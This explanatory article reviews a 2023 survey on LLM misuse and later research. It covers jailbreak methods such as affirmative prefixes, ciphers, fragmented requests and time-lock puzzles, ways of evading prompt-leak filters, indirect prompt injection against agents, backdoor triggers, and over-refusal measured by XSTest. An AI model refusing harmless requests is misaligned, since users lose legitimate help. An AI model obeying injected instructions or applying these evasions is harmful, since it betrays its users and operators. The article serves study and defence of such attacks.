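# The 2023 survey by Maximilian Mozes and colleagues on preventing misuse of large language models

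## What the survey is and how it sorts the problem

*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes: Threats, Prevention Measures, and Vulnerabilities* is a survey of how people can misuse large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, what developers do to prevent that misuse, and how their measures fail. Maximilian Mozes, Xuanli He, Bennett Kleinberg and Lewis Griffin posted it in August 2023 on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The authors read 93 papers on the subject, sorted them under three headings and summarised what each had found, but ran no experiments of their own.

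OpenAI had released ChatGPT only nine months earlier. By August the chatbot reportedly had more than 100 million users, and newspapers were writing about the tricks that made it misbehave. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London (UCL) funded the survey, which helps explain why it starts from what an offender might do with the technology. Griffin had co-written *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), and Xuanli He had worked on watermarks for machine-written text and on defences against tampered training data, both of which the survey covers.

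Mozes was then a final-year PhD student at UCL under Griffin and Kleinberg, according to Data Skeptic's *LLMs for Evil*, the page for a podcast interview about the survey. He researched adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a program gets them wrong while a person still reads the same meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by swapping words, and found that people did this far more efficiently than the best algorithms. Mozes finished his PhD in 2024 and, by March 2026, gave his job as senior research scientist at Cohere, which builds LLMs.

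### How an LLM comes to need safety measures

An LLM writes whole answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this in *pretraining*, when the developer has it predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the predictions, and a large model has many billions of these numbers. A program that has learned to continue any text can also continue a scam letter or malicious code.

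*Fine-tuning* is further, much shorter training on selected examples. Developers use it to turn a text-completion model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning mostly leaves the model's abilities in place but changes how it tends to use them.

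The last item is the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that a service's operator writes and the model receives before the user's message. The survey's example is the system prompt for Snapchat's chatbot, which included instructions never to refer to itself as an AI or express an opinion on controversial topics like politics and religion. The system prompt and the user's message are both ordinary text, and the model gives one more weight than the other only because of its training.

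### Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities

Mozes and colleagues sort the problem into threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities. A *threat* is a harm that an LLM's abilities make possible. They list six: fraud and impersonation, malware, scientific misconduct, misinformation, the leaking of personal data that a model has memorised, and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data). A *prevention measure* is anything meant to stop a threat. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that remains because a prevention measure is imperfect. They discuss two, prompt injection and jailbreaking, both of which use text to get a model to do something its developer or operator tried to prevent.

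The seven kinds of prevention measure are detection of machine-written text, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), filters on the model's output, RLHF, instructions to the model to behave well, methods against memorisation, and methods against data poisoning.

Phishing shows how the parts connect. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. It works better when it mentions things the reader cares about, but writing such emails used to take time. Julian Hazell (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT models the Wikipedia articles of British Members of Parliament and had them write personal emails to 600 MPs, each asking the recipient to open an attachment. By Hazell's figures, Anthropic's model Claude could write 1,000 emails in two hours for about $10. These numbers make the evidence for the threat look stronger than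 it was. As Mozes and colleagues point out, Hazell showed sample emails but did not measure their quality.

The prevention measures are RLHF, which trains the model to refuse to write a phishing email, and a filter to catch the email if the model writes it anyway. Daniel Kang and colleagues (2023) disguised requests for phishing emails, hate speech and other harmful text using old techniques from computer security, such as those that hide a malicious program from a virus scanner. Most of the disguised requests got past OpenAI's filters. Human raters gave ChatGPT's scam and phishing emails high scores for being convincing and for fitting the intended victim. The vulnerability therefore brings the threat back, and Kang's group thought that generating the emails this way could cost less than paying a person to write them.

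### Where the scheme strains

As a reading order this works well. As a classification it has two problems, and they turn out to be connected.

Data poisoning is an odd fit among the threats. Fraud and misinformation are harms to people, whereas poisoning is an attack on a model that does harm later, when somebody relies on the model's answer. In that respect it is much more like a jailbreak than like fraud. The survey is also inconsistent about where it places poisoning. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) found practical ways for an outsider to poison the huge web collections used in pretraining. The survey covers their work under vulnerabilities, in the middle of the pages on prompt injection, although its main discussion of poisoning comes under threats.

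Mozes and colleagues probably classify poisoned web text separately from vulnerabilities because of how they define a vulnerability. They start from the definition used by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which covers any weak point in a computer system that lets an attack succeed, including unintended flaws, intended features that an attacker misuses, and mistakes by users. They keep only the flaws that result from imperfect prevention measures, so an attack exploits a vulnerability only if it gets past a measure meant to stop it. A developer who copies text from the web without checking it has no such measure in place, so poisoned web text does not exploit a vulnerability under this definition.

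Taken literally, the definition has the strange consequence that a developer could eliminate a model's vulnerabilities by removing every safeguard. The problem also arises in practice. The survey mentions WormGPT, a tool that criminals sold for writing malware. It was based on GPT-J, a freely available model with no safety training, so its users had nothing to jailbreak. The survey also lists under jailbreaking an attack by Eric Wallace and colleagues (2019), who found nonsense phrases that made the early model GPT-2 produce racist text. GPT-2 had no safety training either, so the attack does not count as jailbreaking by the survey's own definition.

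The survey was meant to warn developers and users against trusting the defences too much, so it makes sense that it looks at where they fail. But a reader who wants to know how exposed a given system is will need a wider notion of vulnerability.

### A scheme from 2026 that starts with the attacker

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a vulnerability as any weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of an LLM system, including one that someone triggers by accident. They define a threat as a possible harmful event that a vulnerability enables. This reverses the order in the 2023 survey by Mozes and colleagues, where the threat comes first and the vulnerability last.

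Mozes and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the system's life at which the attack enters and by what the attacker has access to. The eight stages are data collection, pretraining, later training for safety, packaging and distribution, the stores of documents and memories that a model consults, prompting, the use of tools, and maintenance. The seven types of attacker include a person who can only send prompts and read the replies, one who controls a web page or an email that the model will later read, one who can influence the training data, and an insider who can change the settings.

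Data poisoning belongs in several places here, because Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask exactly what the attacker has poisoned. Pretraining data, a company's document store and the description of a tool all need different protection. The possible damage also depends on what the model can access. The same hostile text may do nothing in an isolated chatbot but a great deal of damage in an agent (a model that acts through other software) with permission to write to a database. In August 2023 most of the literature concerned chatbots that could only produce text, so a scheme built around harmful text fit it reasonably well.

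The newer scheme also has a drawback, which phishing illustrates. Suppose someone asks a model for a friendly email from the accounts department requesting that the recipient open the attached invoice. The model complies, as it should, since thousands of honest office workers ask for the same thing. Nobody has attacked the model and no component has failed, so the case fits poorly in a survey organised around weaknesses in systems, but it fits easily in one that starts from what an LLM's ordinary abilities make possible.

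### Which papers the authors read, and how many had passed review

Mozes and colleagues gathered their literature from their own knowledge of the field and made no claim to completeness. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) used a more formal procedure for *LLM in the Middle*. They ran a fixed search query through four databases and got 2,217 references. They removed 214 duplicates, cut the rest to 436 based on titles and abstracts, read those in full, added 42 papers cited by those they kept, and ended with 198. Some of the cuts relied on what they call a subjective analysis, but another team could repeat most of the steps, which nobody can do with the 2023 selection. Proportions within that selection describe what four well-informed people had read, which may differ from what the field had produced.

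Mozes and colleagues counted how many of the papers they cited had gone through peer review, leaving out those cited only for a model or a dataset. Of the 36 papers on threats, 27 had been reviewed, compared with 20 of the 42 on prevention measures and only 3 of the 15 on vulnerabilities. Altogether, 43 of the 93 papers, or 46 per cent, had not been reviewed. The evidence that defences fail was therefore the least reviewed, mainly because it was the newest. Mozes and colleagues wrote that the coming months would show how many of the papers on security problems would pass peer review.

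Several of the best-known preprints were later presented at conferences and workshops. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) posted *Jailbroken*, an analysis of why safety training fails, on 5 July 2023 and gave an oral presentation of it that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Kai Greshake and colleagues presented their paper on indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a page that the model reads) at AISec, a workshop on AI and security, in November 2023. Gelei Deng and colleagues presented their automated jailbreaking method at the security conference NDSS in February 2024. In May 2024, Carlini's paper on poisoning web data appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and the paper by Kang's group appeared at one of the symposium's workshops. In October 2024, Xinyue Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreak prompts from online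 forums appeared at the ACM's computer security conference, and Yiming Zhang and Daphne Ippolito's study of how users extract system prompts appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling.

The exception is perhaps the most famous of them, in which Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) searched automatically for strings of characters that stop a model from refusing requests. In May 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp still listed it only as a preprint on its page *Andy Zou*. Reviewers have since accepted papers that use the attack as a standard test, including *HarmBench* (2024), which Zou co-wrote.

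Seven out of eight is a good record, but it is weak evidence about the other preprints. The eight were chosen for this report, not by Mozes and colleagues. They all concern attacks, and famous papers like these are more likely to pass peer review than obscure ones. Two of the seven were accepted at workshops, where review is usually lighter.

The survey seems to have stayed a preprint. dblp's page *Maximilian Mozes* listed no other version in May 2025, and Mozes's homepage still listed it as a 2023 arXiv paper in March 2026. This is a little awkward because the survey ends with a call for peer review, but it doesn't make the survey's summaries less accurate.

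### What the authors ask for, and what has grown up beside peer review

The plea is most of the survey's policy content. Mozes and colleagues propose no law, standard or regulator. They mention that governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the European Union had taken up AI safety, and they ask LLM providers and users to weigh a model's usefulness against its safety. They also cite Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (2023), who argued in *Scientific American* that talk of existential threats from AI distracts from harms already occurring, and that the public and regulators should rely on peer-reviewed work instead. Mozes and colleagues do not take a side on existential threats, but they do say that peer review "remains critical" for identifying the most pressing problems and deciding which to deal with first.

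Peer review is slow. The seven papers took between five and fifteen months to get from preprint to conference. Wei's group, the fastest, had tested Claude 1.3, and Anthropic released Claude 2 within a week of their preprint. Reviewers can still judge whether the experiment and its explanation are sound, but they can't tell a regulator whether a current product has the same vulnerability. An explanation of why safety training fails may outlast the model it came from. A regulator who waited for peer review in 2023 would have had only three of the survey's fifteen papers on vulnerabilities.

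By late 2026 laboratories and governments were also using outside evaluators, who examine a company's models and claims while these are still current. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR checked Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. That danger is different from criminal misuse, but the same method would work for both. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but it found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had seen examples left out of the public version, which an ordinary journal reviewer would not have seen. Anthropic then gave six METR staff access like that of employees, according to its *An update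 on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Outside evaluators work faster than peer reviewers and see more, but they depend on the company's cooperation. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

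## Red teaming, refusal training and content filters against jailbreaks

Years before Anthropic gave METR's staff access like that of employees, it was paying members of the public to attack its models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how 324 crowdworkers in the United States chatted with the company's models and tried to get something offensive or harmful out of them. The workers made 38,961 attempts. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion internal numbers, or parameters. (Mozes and colleagues give the middle size as 23 billion, which looks like a slip.)

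At each size the team tested four versions: a plain model, one whose prompt contained examples of good behaviour, one that drafted 16 answers and showed only the two least harmful, and one trained with RLHF. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The models that picked from 16 drafts were the hardest to attack at every size, but partly because they gave evasive answers. Examples of good behaviour in the prompt made no significant difference, although the same team had earlier found them effective on a fixed set of test questions, which is an easier test than attackers who can change their approach.

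About 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects what a few dozen people thought of trying. A model can try far more. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had DeepMind's model Gopher write 500,000 questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for each offensive reply, and the share rose to over 40 per cent. But the attacking model had found one weakness and repeated it: 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a red team has found, and no amount of red teaming proves that none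 are left.

### How refusal training works and what it costs

Red teaming also supplies data for RLHF. In the experiment by Ganguli's group, the model offered two answers at each turn and the worker picked the more harmful one. The developer uses such pairs to train a *preference model*, an LLM that scores answers instead of writing them, to give the less harmful answer in each pair a higher score. The assistant then answers many prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough training, the assistant refuses to write phishing emails because refusals have scored higher.

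Developers also collect pairs of answers in which people choose the more helpful one, because an assistant could be harmless simply by refusing everything. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that models that did better on helpfulness tended to do worse on harmlessness, and vice versa.

Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive. In *Constitutional AI*, a method that Bai's group published later that year, a model answers harmful prompts, checks its answers against a short list of written principles (the constitution) and rewrites the answers accordingly. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. An AI model then compares answers in place of people, and the rest of the training follows RLHF. According to Mozes and colleagues, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on human judgements.

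Refusal training can also make models turn down harmless requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured this with XSTest, a set of 200 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused almost 40 per cent of them, while GPT-4 refused 6 per cent. Röttger's group chose the prompts to trip models up, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal. The group thought the models were reacting to words like "weapon" and "explode". If so, an attacker who avoids such words has a good chance of getting an answer.

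### Why jailbreaks get past refusal training

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes, one of which they call *competing objectives*. Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement, which the model does because the instruction looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in the model's training text, so the most plausible continuation is the forbidden answer. When Wei's group replaced the phrase with "Hello!", the attack stopped working on GPT-4, which is good evidence for the explanation.

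The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns ciphers, computer encodings and rare languages from the web, but its safety training probably contains few harmful requests in those forms. It can therefore understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei's group based attacks on these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The attacks worked on over 96 per cent of the test prompts, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. The group counted any on-topic answer as a success, without grading its accuracy, so the result is much better evidence of how easily refusals failed than of how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

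They also argued that making models bigger would not help, because it would not resolve the conflict between aims and might lead a model to learn even more codes that its safety training misses. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. The two causes are still a hypothesis, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attackers were still getting past safety training, for instance by combining techniques that a model could resist one at a time.

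### The first filters

A content filter only has to decide whether a text is harmful, so it avoids the conflict between helping users and preventing harm. Good classifiers used to be hard to build because they needed thousands or even millions of labelled examples, and people had to start labelling again whenever the rules changed.

Maximilian Mozes worked on this problem as an intern at Google. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) kept the 62 billion parameters of Google's model PaLM fixed and trained only about 82,000 extra parameters, which the model receives before the text it classifies. On a set of offensive sentences that people had written to fool a classifier, the model did better with 80 labelled examples than an older kind of model had with 24,000. A small organisation could therefore write its own policy and have a working filter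 within a day. However, the team tested the method on offensive and unfriendly language, not on jailbreaks.

Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 666 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, and tested them against three filters available in 2023, including OpenAI's. All three reduced the jailbreaks' success only marginally. One likely reason is that OpenAI's filter covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, but not many other kinds of crime, such as fraud.

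### What the theorems assume

Mozes and colleagues also ask whether safety is achievable in principle, and cite two papers that give pessimistic answers. One of them has little to do with jailbreaks. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that a model cannot be both highly accurate and secure, where a secure model keeps its training data private and withstands poisoned data. They assume that the data come from a great many users who differ widely, and that the model has to memorise much of what these users write. They start from a simpler task, estimating an average when some of the contributors are fake. If honest contributors differ a lot, the fakes are hard to tell from the honest ones, and a method that ignores unusual contributions loses accuracy. They argue that training an LLM securely is unlikely to be easier than this,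 which is plausible but isn't a proof about LLMs. The survey describes the result too broadly, as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attack in general.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) address jailbreaks in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. Each sentence in a prompt that is more typical of the bad part increases that part's weight, and β measures how much evidence an average sentence of this kind supplies. They prove that a prompt of (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β sentences is enough to misalign the model, where a smaller ε means behaviour closer to that of the bad part.

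This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad part becomes rarer. If α is one in a hundred million and β is 5, which fits the ranges that Wolf's group estimated for Meta's Llama models, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 150, so the bad part outweighs the good part after four sentences. If further safety training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences. Weakening a behaviour therefore does little to stop the attack, which fails only if the behaviour is removed completely (an α of zero).

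The theorem assumes that the bad part of the model stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt becomes. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model. For their experiment, Wolf's group fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the ordinary version, which became disagreeable after about three. That fits the theory, but being disagreeable is very different from helping someone make a bomb.

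The theorem is also about what the model writes, so it does not rule out protection by a separate filter that keeps the text from the user. Wolf's group considered a system that generates several answers and shows the best one, and found that an attacker needs only a slightly longer prompt to defeat it. But that system must always show an answer, while a filter can block every one. The survey's statement that the result applies to "any mechanism" short of full removal therefore goes further than the theorem.

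A later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), does cover filters. It uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computing. An attacker locks a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. The model does enough computing to open it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such filter can tell the locked prompts from harmless ones. This is close to a mathematical version of the parity argument by Wei's group, although the model in the proof is contrived.

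Ball's group proved a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, but only for answers whose harmfulness is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much easier to recognise than a discriminatory business plan, so weapons are a promising subject for filters.

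### Filters since 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), concentrates on weapons. The team started with a constitution that listed permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. An LLM wrote example questions and answers of both kinds. The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and disguised them with known jailbreaks. This helps with mismatched generalisation because the filter learns from disguised requests as well as plain ones. They trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model writes it and stop the answer partway if necessary.

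The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let some text through after the filter had detected harm.

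The prototype refused far more requests than later versions, so this test doesn't show that a practical filter was equally strong. The often-quoted increases in refusals and computing come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and which the team tested with automated attacks. It refused over 95 per cent of those attacks, against 14 per cent for the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7 per cent.

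Attackers defeated this design in further testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers scattered a request in fragments through a harmless text, or had the model answer in riddles that made no sense without the question. Four jailbreaks got answers to all the target questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Such tricks also make the model perform worse, because it has to work through the disguise as well as the question. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack of this general kind and to 32 per cent under another.

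Cunningham's group responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the question and the answer together. This filter needed more computing, so they added a lighter classifier in front that passes it only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the lighter classifier is a *linear probe*, which does a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity and adds almost no computing. The theorem by Ball's group does not apply to the probe, because it covers only filters with no access to the model's internals.

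The following figures from Cunningham and colleagues compare the versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in enough detail to be harmful.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Refusals per million exchanges | Computing, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 19 | 730 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 9 | 380 | 150 |
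| Two-stage version | 9 | 360 | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 5 | 500 | 3.5 |

The final version's refusal rate is 0.05 per cent, or 500 per million. Comparing this with the 3,800 per million from 2025 exaggerates the progress, because the older design refused only 730 per million in the newer comparison. The reduction in computing is much more impressive. Some of the 500 refusals will be justified, but most are probably false positives, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with nerve gas.

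The evidence that the final version is also harder to break is weaker. In over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious jailbreak and no universal one. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, but they would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The two-stage version's bounty test also produced no jailbreak that matched an unguarded model on every question, but experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean result in a bounty test is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show what the most skilled attackers could do.

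Cunningham and colleagues themselves write that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find new ways round defences that once worked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

These filters cover weapons, while the survey is mainly about fraud, malware and misinformation. The tests count universal jailbreaks because somebody building a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. A fraudster may need only one good email, so even a jailbreak that works once is useful. The email may also look ordinary, which makes it hard for a filter to classify.

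### Models that anyone can download

A filter works only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or *weights*, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing. Red teaming may still find weaknesses before release, but the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

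One reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing texts about it from the pretraining data. This is closer to the removal that the theorem by Wolf's group calls for. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filtering.

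The method suits specialised knowledge that most users never need. It would do little against phishing, which takes only the ability to write an ordinary email.

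## Prompt injection and data poisoning, and the defences against them

An attacker can carry out prompt injection or data poisoning just by putting text where a model will read it, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot requires talking to it. In prompt injection, the model reads the text while somebody is using it, and in data poisoning, during training. Developers can't simply keep strangers' writing away from a model, because people want it to read web pages and emails for them, and pretraining takes more text than anyone could check.

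### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The system prompt is an operator's easiest defence, because adding a rule takes only a sentence. But the model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as everything else, and only its training makes it prioritise the operator's instructions.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection. A visitor to a website could type part of a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This fix is not available for LLMs, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An LLM only predicts the next token from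 all the text so far, so it has no separate channel for data. If a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

Mozes and colleagues define prompt injection as using a prompt to extract or manipulate a model's system prompt. They follow Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro (2022) in dividing it into two types. In *goal hijacking*, the attacker gets the model to ignore its system prompt, for example by telling a chatbot to disregard its instructions and then asking for its favourite political party. In *prompt leaking*, the attacker gets the model to reveal the system prompt. The survey also covers *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the model will process instead of prompting it directly.

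The survey doesn't distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking very helpfully. It notes that a jailbreaker doesn't necessarily need access to the system prompt, but neither does somebody hijacking a chatbot's goal. Moia and colleagues point out that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish them more clearly. In their account, a jailbreak makes a model break its safety rules, while prompt injection makes it treat the attacker's text as instructions. Getting a bank's chatbot to write poems is therefore prompt injection but not a jailbreak, since poems are harmless. Another difference is that the user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of an indirect injection.

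### Leaked system prompts

A model that seems to reveal its system prompt may be making the prompt up. Zhang and Ippolito therefore put secret prompts into the models' input themselves, so they could compare each answer with the original. They tried five handwritten attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna-13B. According to the survey, the attacks succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time for every model and set of prompts.

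They also tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. It helped, but an attacker can ask the model to put symbols between the words or write the answer in a simple cipher. The filter then finds no match, and the attacker can easily recover the original text.

System prompts continue to leak. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), reported that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted the full system prompt of Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's coding tool a little over two hours after the model's release in November. The leaked text had 953,659 characters and described 128 tools. Anthropic had published a system prompt of 31,881 characters on the same day. Zhang and Ippolito's difficulty applies here too, because outsiders can compare the leak only with the published text, which is about 3 per cent as long.

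A leaked system prompt is harmless if it contains only general advice on tone, but not if it contains a password. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend assuming that users can recover system prompts and keeping secrets out of them. This is a better defence than the five-word filter because it still works after the prompt has leaked.

### When the model can act

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that instructions hidden in the code of a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. Other researchers hid instructions in images and sound recordings. At that time a hijacked chatbot could mislead its user or try to trick them into giving away information.

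An agent with access to email, files and payments may follow instructions in a stranger's message and send the stranger the user's files. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an indirect injection extract data without the user clicking on anything.

AI companies now publish some measurements of how often such attacks work, many of them in *system cards*, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat's summary of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 per cent,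 or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate over 200 attempts is lower, which suggests that some attacks work easily on the model and others fail however often the attacker tries. Still, a company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a computer.

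Later models seem to do better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, although its overall resistance to attacks on agents was about the same as that of two earlier models. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which Cross reported in October, were 99.99 per cent robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, so about one direct attack in 10,000 worked, compared with one indirect attack in 35. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be used to rank the models. OpenAI's figures do suggest that indirect injection is harder to defend against, and it matters most for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

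### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. The argument shows that current LLMs offer no guarantee, though their failure rate could still be very low. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, so even a rate of one in 35 is far too high for an agent that can make payments.

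In the NCSC article, David C therefore recommends limiting the damage. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its special permissions by someone who lacks them. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's permissions. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the user's private files. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he says, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

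The article gives less support to filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. It acknowledges that marking external text as data makes attacks harder. It also recommends logging what the model does, since an attacker will probably fail a few times before succeeding.

The permissions rule is safe but restrictive. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice that a stranger sent by email. The assistant has to read the stranger's email before paying, and the stranger has no permission to make payments, so the rule blocks the payment the user asked for.

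*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that is meant to allow such tasks. One LLM receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second LLM reads the email and extracts the two numbers, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before making the payment, it checks the operator's rules, which might require the user to confirm any account number that came from an email.

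A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, because the LLM that writes the program never reads the email. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, while an unprotected system completed 84 per cent. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Somebody has to write the rules, and users who see too many requests for confirmation may start approving them without reading. CaMeL also can't stop a stranger's text from distorting a summary of that text. For an agent that handles money, though, the protection seems worth the drop of seven percentage points in tasks completed.

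### Backdoors in the training data

Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The survey's example is a program that learns to label film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker adds training reviews that mention James Bond and labels them all negative. The trained program labels other reviews correctly, but it labels any review that mentions James Bond as negative. This hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, and the name is its *trigger*. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

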